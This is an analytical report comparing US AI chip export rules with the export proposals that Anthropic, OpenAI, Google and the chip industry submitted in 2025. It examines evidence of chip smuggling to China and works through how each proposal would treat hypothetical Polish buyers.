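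Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, a Tier 2 country, in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier. The surge suggests that buyers were hurrying to beat the rule's deadline, but it does not show who they were, because genuine Malaysian data centre companies and smugglers had the same reason to order early.

Anthropic also wanted Tier 2 countries to be able to qualify for more chips. The rule already let BIS double a country's cap in return for its government's assurances. Anthropic suggested that countries with strong data centre security could move up a tier. Under its proposal, countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would have to align their export controls with American ones, act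 against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. The chance to change tiers would have loosened the rule for some buyers, which suggests that Anthropic's aim was not simply to keep chips out of foreign hands.

Anthropic's proposal to lower the no-licence threshold would have affected smaller buyers. Anthropic valued an order of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million and thought this was a lot to let through without review, particularly as such orders did not count towards a country's cap. It suggested leaving the new figure to the End-User Review Committee, in which the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments vet foreign buyers.

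Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary published the next day, warned that smugglers could make repeated purchases just below the limit. The rule made this harder than Anthropic implied, because all companies under one parent shared a single allowance. A smuggler would have needed several companies with no visible common owner, but smugglers do set up such companies. Ten of them could together have bought 17,000 H100s a year, worth $400 million, in a country with a cap of about 50,000. With a lower limit, the smuggler would have needed more companies, but more universities and ordinary businesses would also have had to apply for licences.

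Anthropic also asked for more money, analysts and monitoring for BIS, arguing that controls work only if someone enforces them. It recommended "appropriate" export restrictions on certain model weights without describing them.

### How far behind Chinese chips were

Anthropic compared the computing performance per watt of four chips to show that China could not replace American chips. The table below uses Anthropic's figures and adds each chip's TPP. The GB200 figures are for one of the two graphics processors in each unit.

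| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Watts | Trillion operations a second per watt | TPP, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 5,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 | 5,100 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 40,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 | 12,500 |

Anthropic's arithmetic is correct. Huawei's 910C does half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. The 910C is only 14 per cent more efficient than Huawei's 2019 chip, while the GB200 is 167 per cent more efficient than Nvidia's A100.

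However, a country with enough electricity can run less efficient chips and pay a larger power bill, so efficiency is not the best measure of China's shortage. Anthropic acknowledged that Huawei's complete systems could match or exceed Nvidia's. The 910C's TPP is more than two and a half times the export threshold and about five times the H20's, so Chinese developers who could get Huawei's chip were not limited to the performance of the chips they could import.

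The more serious limit on Huawei is how many good chips it can make. Anthropic cited a report that only 20 per cent of Huawei's earlier 910B chips came out free of defects, a share that had not improved in five years. Later estimates support Anthropic's conclusion better than its own table does. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. The software for Chinese chips is also buggy and poorly documented, which is one reason Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they could get them.

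Anthropic also used Epoch's data to argue that the controls had "seemingly slowed" Chinese developers. It wrote that the computation used to train Chinese models had been catching up with American levels until late 2021, but had since grown threefold a year, compared with fivefold for American companies.

The timing does not fit this explanation. Epoch AI took the ten largest models at each point in time from China and the ten largest from everywhere else, then kept those that work with language. It fitted a growth trend to each group and allowed the trend to change once. The Chinese trend changed in October 2021, a year before BIS introduced the first chip controls. Another version of the analysis puts the change in April 2021. The controls may have kept Chinese growth low after 2022, but they cannot have started the slowdown. Restrictions from Trump's first term might have contributed,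 but Epoch's method cannot identify a cause.

Anthropic also called Epoch's faster-growing group American, though it included every country outside China. This matters less, because American companies trained most of the largest models. The difference in growth was real and compounds quickly. At Epoch's exact rates of 2.9 and 4.8 times a year, training computation grows about 24-fold in three years in China and about 110-fold elsewhere. The data therefore give much stronger support to Anthropic's claim that China was falling behind than to its explanation of why.

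### DeepSeek and Amodei's essay

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a much lower reported cost. Amodei argued that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls still mattered, even if R1 suggested that Chinese developers needed fewer chips.

Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard was already falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's underlying model, V3, was perhaps a factor of two behind American models from a year earlier, so a training cost eight times lower than theirs would have been normal progress. Amodei also argued that cheaper training would not reduce demand for chips, because companies spend whatever they save on training better models. He expected that AI that surpasses almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and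 would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might take the lead militarily. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would be ahead for a time, and might use AI to extend their lead.

Anthropic's comment followed the same reasoning but gave a different account of DeepSeek. It quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the chip embargo was the company's main constraint and that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same results. Amodei had written that DeepSeek's resources were not substantially more limited than those of American AI companies. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had.

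Both accounts could be true if the shortage was modest in early 2025 and DeepSeek expected it to get worse. Amodei did expect the gap to widen with the next generation of chips. But Anthropic's comment used DeepSeek as proof that the controls were already working and left out Amodei's assessment, which weakens that argument.

Liang's "two to four times" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it comes from what Liang called data efficiency (how much a model learns from the same data), which export controls do not affect. In its public summary, Anthropic wrongly presented the controls as the cause, writing that chip restrictions were forcing Chinese companies to use "2-4x more power". Readers could also mistake that phrase for a claim about electricity.

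Anthropic also mistakenly cited Amodei's essay to support its statement that Trump's first administration had correctly seen AI's importance to competition with China. The essay does not mention that administration.

Amodei's essay gives more detail about DeepSeek's chips. He described a mix of H100s, which DeepSeek could only have obtained through smuggling; H800s, which Nvidia had probably shipped before the October 2023 controls; and H20s, which were still legal. He took the mix as a sign that the controls were gradually working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. He also wanted the government to ban the H20. The government had restricted it by the time Anthropic filed its comment, and the company applauded the decision.

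### The smuggling dispute

Anthropic's examples of smuggling vary widely in quality. One was a "major" operation that sent 53,000 American chips worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company. At about $226 each, these chips were far too cheap to be AI accelerators, the specialised processors that the rule was about. An H100 cost around $23,500 by Anthropic's own valuation of the no-licence threshold. The operation also began in August 2020, two years before the United States introduced its AI chip controls.

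Anthropic also mentioned two smuggling cases, one with processors hidden in a false pregnancy belly and one with graphics processors packed alongside live lobsters. According to TechSpot, the woman with the false belly had 202 Intel processors, and Hong Kong customs officers found 70 high-end "computer display cards" with the lobsters. Anthropic identifies the Intel processors in a footnote as a model for ordinary personal computers. Neither case shows that anyone could smuggle enough AI chips for a data centre this way.

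Anthropic's comment also cited better evidence of smuggling, including a fraud case that prosecutors in Singapore had brought over $390 million worth of servers, which Anthropic said contained Nvidia chips destined for DeepSeek. It also cited reporting that several smuggling groups regularly handled deals worth more than $100 million.

In response to reports of smuggling, an Nvidia spokesperson quoted by Fortune said that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy electronics in baby bumps. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to Fortune, he told Bloomberg News that a complete Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves.

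Smugglers can order servers through a company in Singapore or Malaysia and send them on as ordinary freight, so they don't need to hide a heavy system under clothing. Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, contradicted Huang's claim.

In June, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers had to infer hidden trade from public evidence. The evidence CNAS cites includes reports that one smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s and that another handled an order worth $103 million.

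The Financial Times found in July that traders had sold about $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in China, including the B200, one of the company's most powerful. Nvidia again said it had no evidence of diversion, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

The evidence of chip smuggling was stronger by 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and investigative reporting to trace smuggled or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimated a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch also found in customs records that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to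 China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, May 2026) reported on smuggling to Russia as well as China.

These figures are also evidence against some of what Amodei had written. In his January 2025 essay, he wrote that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. At Anthropic's price for an H100, Epoch's median estimate would be worth about $15.5 billion, and the top of its range is well over a million chips. Amodei's main fear, that China might get millions of chips, was reasonable, but smuggling was a larger part of the problem than he suggested.

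Huang changed position on 3 December 2026, in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) lists first his admission that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers who sell to data centres and cloud companies. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer" and maintained that Nvidia complied with export law and never knowingly diverted chips.

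Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after getting the impression that Megaspeed did not want inspectors to look in all of its boxes.

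Huang therefore already knew of the investigation when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and Nvidia repeated the denial the month after it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof against it, although the Justice Department was still investigating. But Nvidia had more reason for doubt than its public statements suggested.

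Megaspeed's imports also help test whether the Diffusion Rule would have helped. The 2023 controls did not require a licence to send AI chips to a Singapore company unless its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country. The $120 million order priced each H100, with its share of a server, at $50,000. At that price, Megaspeed's imports would amount to about 90,000 chips, nearly twice what BIS would have licensed for all of Singapore under the ordinary cap. If the rule had been in force throughout, exporters would have needed BIS's approval for nearly all of those sales. This supports Anthropic's argument for a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS would still have needed the staff to find out who owned the buyer and where its servers went.

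### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comment on 15 April, a month early, to give the administration time to act before companies had to comply. It also appealed to Trump's own policy, citing his executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It complained that the Biden administration had drawn up the rule without formally consulting industry, and that the rule covered a vast range of ordinary computing products with no connection to national security. The rule did cover some older chips, such as the A100.

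The association's main economic argument was that customers facing caps and paperwork would turn to other suppliers, including less advanced ones. It had given a similar warning about the October 2023 controls, and now cited the foreign expansion of Alibaba's cloud business and a Huawei data centre in Egypt. These examples show that Chinese companies wanted foreign customers, but not that China had enough chips to supply them. Amodei had noted in January that there was no significant cluster of Huawei's AI chips outside China, and Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output suggests that few countries could have replaced Nvidia with Huawei in 2025 or 2026. The association's concern is more plausible over a longer period, since a country that expects to face caps has a reason to help build up another supplier.

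The association's criticism of the country groups was easier to defend. BIS already had lists of low-risk countries for other export controls, and the association asked it to use those. The association said BIS had put more than twenty NATO allies, including Poland and Czechia, in Tier 2, and found this inexplicable. The correct number is 19, which is still more than half of the alliance.

The association also objected that every Tier 2 country had the same cap, whatever its size. The cap of about 50,000 H100s would allow one for every 13 or so people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India. The association expected exporters to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to block competitors, and said that a single large cloud company could use up a country's whole cap. This last point is less convincing, because a large American cloud company would probably have obtained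 validated end user status, and its chips would then not have counted towards the cap.

The association also objected to universal status, arguing that it would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies at the expense of smaller American providers. Microsoft and Google would have been among the likely beneficiaries. The association added that the rule limited how much computing power American operators could place abroad without helping them build more at home. This is a fair reply to Anthropic's argument about displaced data centres, because limiting construction abroad does not increase the electricity supply in the United States.

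Under the Diffusion Rule, an operator replacing a failed chip might need a licence that counted towards a country's cap, even though the country gained no computing power. A separate BIS rule of January 2025 treated many unfinished chips as controlled AI chips. In the association's example, chips with a combined TPP of 0.9 million passed through several countries during manufacturing, and BIS counted them as 2.7 million. The Diffusion Rule's licence exception for chip development and production might have prevented much of this, because BIS counted only licensed shipments. The association thought the exception was too narrow because it left out repair and refurbishment.

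The association disagreed with Anthropic most clearly over the no-licence threshold. Anthropic wanted to lower it, while the association said it was already out of date. Some of its members had nearly quadrupled the TPP of their products in two years and expected it to keep doubling or tripling. The annual allowance of 26.9 million TPP would cover 1,700 H100s but only about 670 of the GB200's processors, or nine of Nvidia's 72-processor systems. The association also wanted the exception to cover sales through distributors when the manufacturer knew who the final customer was.

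Which of them was right depends on the threshold's purpose. BIS meant it to exempt buyers whose clusters were too small for the most advanced models. The computation used for those models was growing nearly fivefold a year, so a fixed allowance would soon have been stricter than that purpose required. Smuggling is still a reason to keep the allowance low, because one buyer in China can combine chips from many small orders. The association did not propose another way to prevent this.

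The association and Anthropic agreed that BIS might not have the resources to enforce the rule. Anthropic concluded that BIS needed more money, while the association concluded that the rule needed to be simpler.

Near the end of its comment, the association noted that customers could also use AI chips without possessing them, by renting them, and that chip companies had no control over this. It had skipped BIS's question about cloud computing in 2024, and it still did not ask for limits on renting. Any such limits would have fallen on cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google.

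## Submissions to the White House on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy, the AI Action Plan, which it published that July. Anthropic replied on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google on 13 March, several weeks before Anthropic and the Semiconductor Industry Association commented on the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies then still expected the Diffusion Rule to apply to them from 15 May, and Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China. Microsoft also replied, and the government published its filing, but press accounts of it mention no request about chip exports. There is no sign of a reply from Nvidia.

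### The request and its limits

President Trump called for the plan in an executive order of 23 January. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, led the consultation. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) asked for the highest-priority policy actions and suggested about twenty subjects, including energy and intellectual property, with export controls listed last.

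Responses were voluntary and could cover any relevant subject in up to 15 pages, so a company's silence on an export question is hard to interpret. The company may have had no view, or it may have preferred to raise the matter with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which was taking separate comments on the Diffusion Rule until 15 May. OSTP does not write export rules, so a company could at most hope for a strategy that pushed BIS towards the rules the company wanted.

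Every reply also had to state that the government could publish it and that it contained no confidential business information, so the companies could not support their arguments with private sales figures. They also had good reason to flatter the new administration. OpenAI opened with a quotation from Trump, Google quoted Vice President Vance, and Anthropic traced the chip controls to Trump's first term. Their specific requests are therefore better evidence of what they wanted than the language around them.

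NITRD (2025), the federal office that collected the replies, published 10,068 of them on 24 April. On chip exports, the three companies asked for the following:

| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the export section | About three pages | Two paragraphs | Just over a page |
| Country groups | Keep three, but move many countries to the top one | No request | No change |
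| Country caps | Abolish them | No specific request | No change |
| No-licence threshold | No request | No request | Lower it |
| Chips sold to China | Possibly control more of them | No request | Control the H20 |
| Model weights | Balanced controls, "if any" | No request | "Appropriate" limits on some weights |
| BIS | No request | More resources and faster licensing | More money for enforcement |

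### OpenAI's three tiers

Of the three companies, only OpenAI proposed redesigning the Diffusion Rule. Its vice president for global affairs proposed that the government apply a "commercial growth lens" to foreign countries (Lehane, 2025).

The idea comes from business planning, where a product's total addressable market is everyone who might buy it and its serviceable addressable market is the part that the seller can realistically supply. Lehane defined the total market for American AI as the world except China and its few allies, and the serviceable market as the countries that would rather build their AI on "democratic rails" than on Chinese ones. The government would try to get as many of those countries as possible to commit.

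A strategy that only kept chips away from China would fail by OpenAI's standard if other countries adopted Chinese AI in the meantime. BIS had also considered foreign sales when it wrote the Diffusion Rule, but gave them less weight.

OpenAI kept the rule's three groups of countries but changed the criteria for each. It numbered them Tiers I, II and III, which helps distinguish them from the original rule's Tiers 1, 2 and 3.

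Tier I would include American allies, along with other countries that posed a fairly low risk of diversion and committed to follow democratic AI principles that the American government would set out. OpenAI listed three such principles: free and fair competition, freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools within common safety standards, and a bar on governments using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states.

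Tier II would contain only countries with a history of failing to stop controlled chips or other American intellectual property from reaching Tier III countries. Tier III would contain China and the other countries under an American arms embargo, much as in the original rule.

OpenAI's plan would mainly have reversed the default. BIS had put a country in Tier 2 unless it was one of 18 chosen allies and partners. Under OpenAI's plan, a friendly country would start in the top tier and drop to Tier 2 only if it had a bad record. Fortune had suggested in January that Trump might like to use chip licences to bargain with Tier 2 countries, and the plan would have left his administration with fewer of them.

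The tests do not cover every country. The United Arab Emirates is not under an American arms embargo, so it would not be in Tier III. Its hereditary rulers might have struggled to satisfy the principle about government power, which would keep it out of Tier I. But OpenAI limited Tier II to countries with a record of diversion, so unless officials found such a record, the Emirates would not fit in any tier. In practice, the government would have had to make a political decision.

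The diversion test is also vague. Nearly every country has let some American intellectual property reach China, so officials could have used a broad reading to put almost any country in Tier II. Even under a narrow reading, a country acquires a record only after chips have been diverted, so smugglers could move to a country with no record and buy large quantities there before the US government reacted. A country cap limits the possible loss in advance, but as the Diffusion Rule's critics pointed out, it also limits honest buyers.

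OpenAI wanted to abolish the caps on each country's total computing power. It listed this among the steps for expanding sales in its proposed Tier I. The original top tier had no caps, so within Tier I the change would have affected only countries promoted from the old Tier 2. But OpenAI then said the same steps should apply in Tier II, so its plan, taken literally, would have removed the caps everywhere outside Tier III.

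In place of the caps, OpenAI relied on security conditions for data centres. In Tier I, these could include:

- no dealings with the military or intelligence services of Tier III countries
- no Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips
- no AI models that violate users' privacy or create security risks such as theft of intellectual property
- control by a company with its headquarters in a Tier I country
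- regularly updated protection for computer systems, staff access and model weights

For a company already in Tier 1, these conditions would have been stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which mostly required a signed certificate. BIS had applied its demands about Chinese equipment only to operators that wanted validated end user status.

In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation and how best*, a comparison of the companies' proposals for Fortune, Meyer (2025) reported that OpenAI had suggested a global ban on both Huawei chips and certain Chinese models. OpenAI's wording was a little narrower. It called for coordinated global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, and included the limit on models as one possible condition for data centres. Meyer noted that many readers took that limit to be aimed at DeepSeek.

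DeepSeek competes with OpenAI, so OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in the limit on models. It also gave security reasons. Chinese law can require DeepSeek to hand over users' data, and Lehane warned that the government could force the company to manipulate its models. The data risk applies to DeepSeek's own online service. A data centre in Warsaw or Delhi that runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own servers does not have to send anything to China, though the downloaded weights could still contain hidden manipulation.

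OpenAI also warned that China would use the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, to spread systems like DeepSeek's. This argument was stronger for models than for chips, because Huawei made too few AI chips to supply much of the world in 2025, while anyone could download DeepSeek's models for free. But a country that received more Nvidia chips could use them to run DeepSeek. Abolishing the caps would have spread American hardware without necessarily spreading American AI, which may be one reason OpenAI combined it with limits on Chinese models.

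A buyer in a Tier II country would have to meet all the Tier I security conditions, plus extra rules on corporate governance and technical protection against diversion. As an example of such protection, OpenAI gave hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into chips or servers that could, for instance, report where a chip is. The Semiconductor Industry Association had warned BIS in 2024 that foreign customers would avoid chips they suspected the US government could monitor. OpenAI also asked for public-private partnerships to develop the technology, so it evidently did not consider it ready for buyers to install.

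Tier II countries would have a published route to Tier I, and the United States would help them improve their security. OpenAI also proposed a "Compact for AI", in which allied countries would make it easier to finance and supply data centres and would agree on common standards for protecting them.

### Google's objection to the burden on cloud providers

Google wrote much less about exports, although its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) was 12 pages long and the limit was 15. It explained that it planned to send a detailed analysis of the Diffusion Rule by the 15 May deadline. It is not established whether Google did so.

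Google supported the security aims of export controls but wanted the controls to preserve "legitimate market access" for American businesses. It mainly complained that the Biden administration's AI export rules, including the Diffusion Rule, might weaken American competitiveness by placing "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It did not specify these burdens or say who faced lighter ones.

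The AI diffusion rule treated American providers less favourably than foreign ones in one respect. It would have required American companies with universal validated status, the authorisation that would have let Google build data centres in most of the world, to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. French or Japanese companies would have had no equivalent duty at home or in the United States.

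The disadvantage to American companies would have varied by country. Suppose an American and a French cloud company each owned the equivalent of one million H100s. Each could place up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so the French company would have had no advantage in India. It would have had an advantage in Germany or Japan, because the American company could place only 500,000 chips outside the United States.

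Google may also have been thinking of the reporting and security duties of validated operators, which would have been expensive, though a large company could spread the cost over many more customers than a small one could. A month later, the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that universal status would favour a few large cloud companies at the expense of smaller American providers. Both could be right, since a rule can put Google at a disadvantage against foreign competitors while protecting it from smaller American ones.

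Google wanted BIS to have adequate resources, simplify licensing, work with other governments on compliance, and consider the wider AI industry as well as limits on hardware. It also suggested that BIS adopt advanced AI tools to monitor supply chains and detect smuggling. Google sells AI tools, and elsewhere in the filing it urged the government to buy more of them, but the suggestion was reasonable for an agency that has to find a few suspicious sales among thousands of ordinary ones.

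Google's filing shows clearly that the company disliked the Diffusion Rule, but gives little idea of what it wanted instead. Google did not ask for more countries in the top tier or for a different cap, and it did not mention the H20.

### Anthropic and the H20

Anthropic (2025) put control of the H20 first in its list of export recommendations. Its April comment on the Diffusion Rule left out this request because the government had acted by then, but repeated the other three, on agreements about smuggling, the no-licence threshold and funding for BIS.

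Anthropic conceded that the H20 was worse than the H100 for the initial training of a model. But it argued that the H20 was excellent at generating text, and that text generation had become an important part of training the latest models.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a developer gives a model problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming exercises. The model attempts each problem many times. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely, and repeats the process. A large share of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same work a model does when it answers a user.

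Memory speed matters a great deal for this work. To write one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, a chip running a model with 70 gigabytes of weights has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most 57 tokens a second. The H100 reads about 3,350 and can write at most 48. The H20 is about a fifth faster at this task, though it has only a seventh of the H100's computing power.

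The comparison makes the H20 look somewhat better than it is. Developers usually have a chip write many texts at once, so it can read the weights once for all of them. The more texts the chip handles together, the more its computing power matters, and the H100 can again outperform the H20. But Anthropic's basic point was correct. BIS was deciding which chips to control by their total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, neither of which measures memory speed, so it underestimated what the H20 could do.

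Anthropic called this a "loophole". Nvidia had followed the rules as written. BIS had chosen thresholds that made sense when developers used most of their computing for initial training, and reinforcement learning made those thresholds less suitable.

OpenAI came close to making the same request. It wrote only that the government "could" expand controls on Tier III to cover advanced chips needed for reinforcement learning and large-scale inference (running trained models). The H20 was the obvious example of a chip that was good at both and still legal to sell in China, but OpenAI did not name it. OpenAI also suggested controlling components used to make AI chips and data centres. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* accurately summarised OpenAI's overall position as stronger controls on China and lighter ones on democratic countries.

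The Commerce Department stopped sales of the H20 to China in April, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). Anthropic had asked for this a month earlier, but the timing does not prove that it persuaded anyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for a ban in January, and OpenAI had made a similar suggestion. The filing shows that Anthropic wanted the restriction before it existed, which its praise for the decision in April could not have shown.

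Anthropic was less careful about the effect of the existing controls, telling OSTP that they had "effectively constrained" rival states from making significant advances in AI. DeepSeek had released R1 weeks before, and OpenAI thought R1 showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Amodei had argued in January that the cost of V3, the model underlying R1, was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs. His argument would make V3's low cost weak evidence that the controls had failed, but it does not support Anthropic's claim that they had prevented significant advances.

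### Stolen models and scarce electricity

Anthropic warned that a foreign government unable to buy enough chips to train an advanced model might steal a finished one instead, a danger the other two companies mentioned only briefly. It said the theft of even one model could seriously damage the whole system of export controls, because the thief would have the model without needing the chips used to train it.

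Anthropic wanted AI companies and intelligence agencies to share information about threats, and asked for new security standards for the computer clusters that train and run models. It also wanted intelligence agencies to make foreign AI development a top priority, partly to support export controls. Some of these measures would have cost the company money. They make its position more coherent, since chip controls give the United States little advantage if anyone can copy the models.

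The H20 also mattered because anyone who stole a model would need chips to run it. A country with a stolen model and a large supply of H20s could have used the model widely.

OpenAI also wanted model weights to be secure, but was doubtful about controlling their export. It wrote that any such controls should help American models compete with Chinese ones abroad. The Diffusion Rule's controls on weights would have restricted where both OpenAI and Anthropic could store their most advanced models, but Anthropic still supported limits on "certain" weights.

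Google and Anthropic both wanted more resources for BIS, while OpenAI did not raise the subject. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, found similar calls in most of the submissions it compared. It also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all worried that badly designed controls could speed up foreign AI development. This fits Google and OpenAI better than Anthropic, which asked only for stricter measures in its section on export controls. Anthropic did worry about foreign countries gaining AI infrastructure, but it attributed that risk to electricity shortages in the United States.

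Anthropic forecast that by 2027 training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of power, and it asked the government to aim for 50 more gigawatts for AI by that year. It warned that without this power, American developers might have to move abroad or delay their work. It added that some authoritarian governments were already courting American AI companies with cheap energy, citing two articles about the Middle East.

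Google agreed that power was the problem, calling a possible lack of new energy supply the "core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term. This strengthens the objection to Anthropic's April defence of the country caps, since limiting construction abroad does not help American sites that lack electricity. Anthropic's request for 50 gigawatts partly addresses the objection, but it also means the caps would have needed new power plants to bring much construction to the United States.

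The Diffusion Rule had already dealt with the most extreme version of Anthropic's fear, because it would have kept the largest training clusters out of the Gulf whether or not the United States had enough power. An American company with universal status could put only 7 per cent of its computing power in any one Tier 2 country, such as the Emirates. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a five-gigawatt cluster would hold about 3.6 million of them. To build one in the Emirates, a company would have needed the equivalent of more than 50 million H100s worldwide.

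### What Microsoft and Nvidia told the White House

PYMNTS listed Microsoft among the companies whose replies the government published. Its summary of Microsoft's requests covers computing and energy, data access, security, and worker training. Before the deadline, Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) had described Microsoft's own summary of its filing in similar terms. Microsoft wanted faster permits for data centres, a stronger electricity grid, more reliable supply chains and protection against AI fraud.

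Neither outlet reported a request from Microsoft about chip exports. Searches did not find the full filing, so it may contain a passage on exports that both left out. Meyer, writing two days after the deadline, took Microsoft's position on exports from a February article by its president, Brad Smith, who wanted more countries in Tier 1. That article shows Microsoft cared about the issue, so if its filing did leave exports out, the company may have thought that Smith had already made the case, or that BIS was the better audience.

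Searches found no submission from Nvidia either, although one may exist among the 10,068 received. The nearest substitute is its January statement on the Diffusion Rule, in which Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and complained that it would restrict "mainstream" computing. That statement was a protest against the outgoing Biden administration, so it is not directly comparable with what the other companies asked of Trump's officials in March.

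### Poland under each proposal

BIS put Poland in Tier 2 of the Diffusion Rule, even though Poland belongs to NATO and the European Union. Under the October 2023 controls, a Polish company could import any number of AI chips without a licence, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country. The Diffusion Rule would have changed that from May 2025.

In a hypothetical example, a Polish research institute wants 1,200 H100s, a Polish cloud company wants 20,000, and an American cloud company wants 60,000 for a new data centre near Warsaw.

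Under the Diffusion Rule, the institute's order would come to 19 million TPP, below the no-licence threshold of 26.9 million, so the institute could buy the chips after the exporter notified BIS. The Polish cloud company's order, at 316 million TPP, would need a licence and would use up 40 per cent of Poland's cap for 2025 to 2027. The company could avoid the cap by obtaining national validated status, for which it would probably need help from the Polish government.

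The American company's 60,000 chips would exceed Poland's cap of about 50,000, so it would need universal validated status. Because of the 7 per cent limit, it would also have to own the equivalent of at least 857,000 H100s worldwide. Microsoft or Google might have managed this, but a smaller American provider would not.

OpenAI did not say which countries it would promote. As an American ally, Poland would have had a strong claim to Tier I, unless officials concluded that it had let chips through to China. In Tier I, all three buyers could have placed their orders without a cap. The Polish cloud company would have met the condition on corporate control because its headquarters would be in a Tier I country. The 7 per cent limit would no longer have applied to the American company in Poland, since BIS imposed it only outside Tier I. In return, the three buyers might have had to do without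 Huawei equipment and some Chinese models, and meet OpenAI's other security conditions.

Anthropic's March proposals would have left Poland in Tier 2, with the same cap. Anthropic wanted to reduce the number of H100s that Tier 2 countries could import without review, which Meyer described as tighter controls on the number they could import. It proposed no new figure. If officials had chosen 500 chips, the research institute would have needed a licence, and its order would have used 2.4 per cent of Poland's cap. BIS would presumably have approved the order while there was room under the cap, so the institute would have received its chips, but later. The two cloud companies already needed BIS's authorisation, so nothing would have changed for them. The agreements Anthropic proposed to prevent smuggling were for high-risk countries, which would probably not have included Poland.

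| Buyer in Poland | Diffusion Rule | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's March proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute, 1,200 chips | No licence | No cap, with security conditions | A licence, if the new threshold was below 1,200 |
| Polish cloud company, 20,000 chips | A licence, using 40 per cent of the cap, or national status | No cap, with security conditions | As under the Diffusion Rule |
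| American cloud company, 60,000 chips | Universal status and at least 857,000 chips worldwide | No cap, with security conditions | As under the Diffusion Rule |

Google's filing is too general to apply to the three buyers in the same way. Faster licensing would have helped the Polish cloud company, and lighter burdens on American providers would presumably have helped the third buyer, but Google did not say how many chips either should be able to install. Nvidia's January statement implied that the government should drop the Diffusion Rule. Poland would then have gone back to the 2023 controls, and none of the three buyers would have needed a licence.

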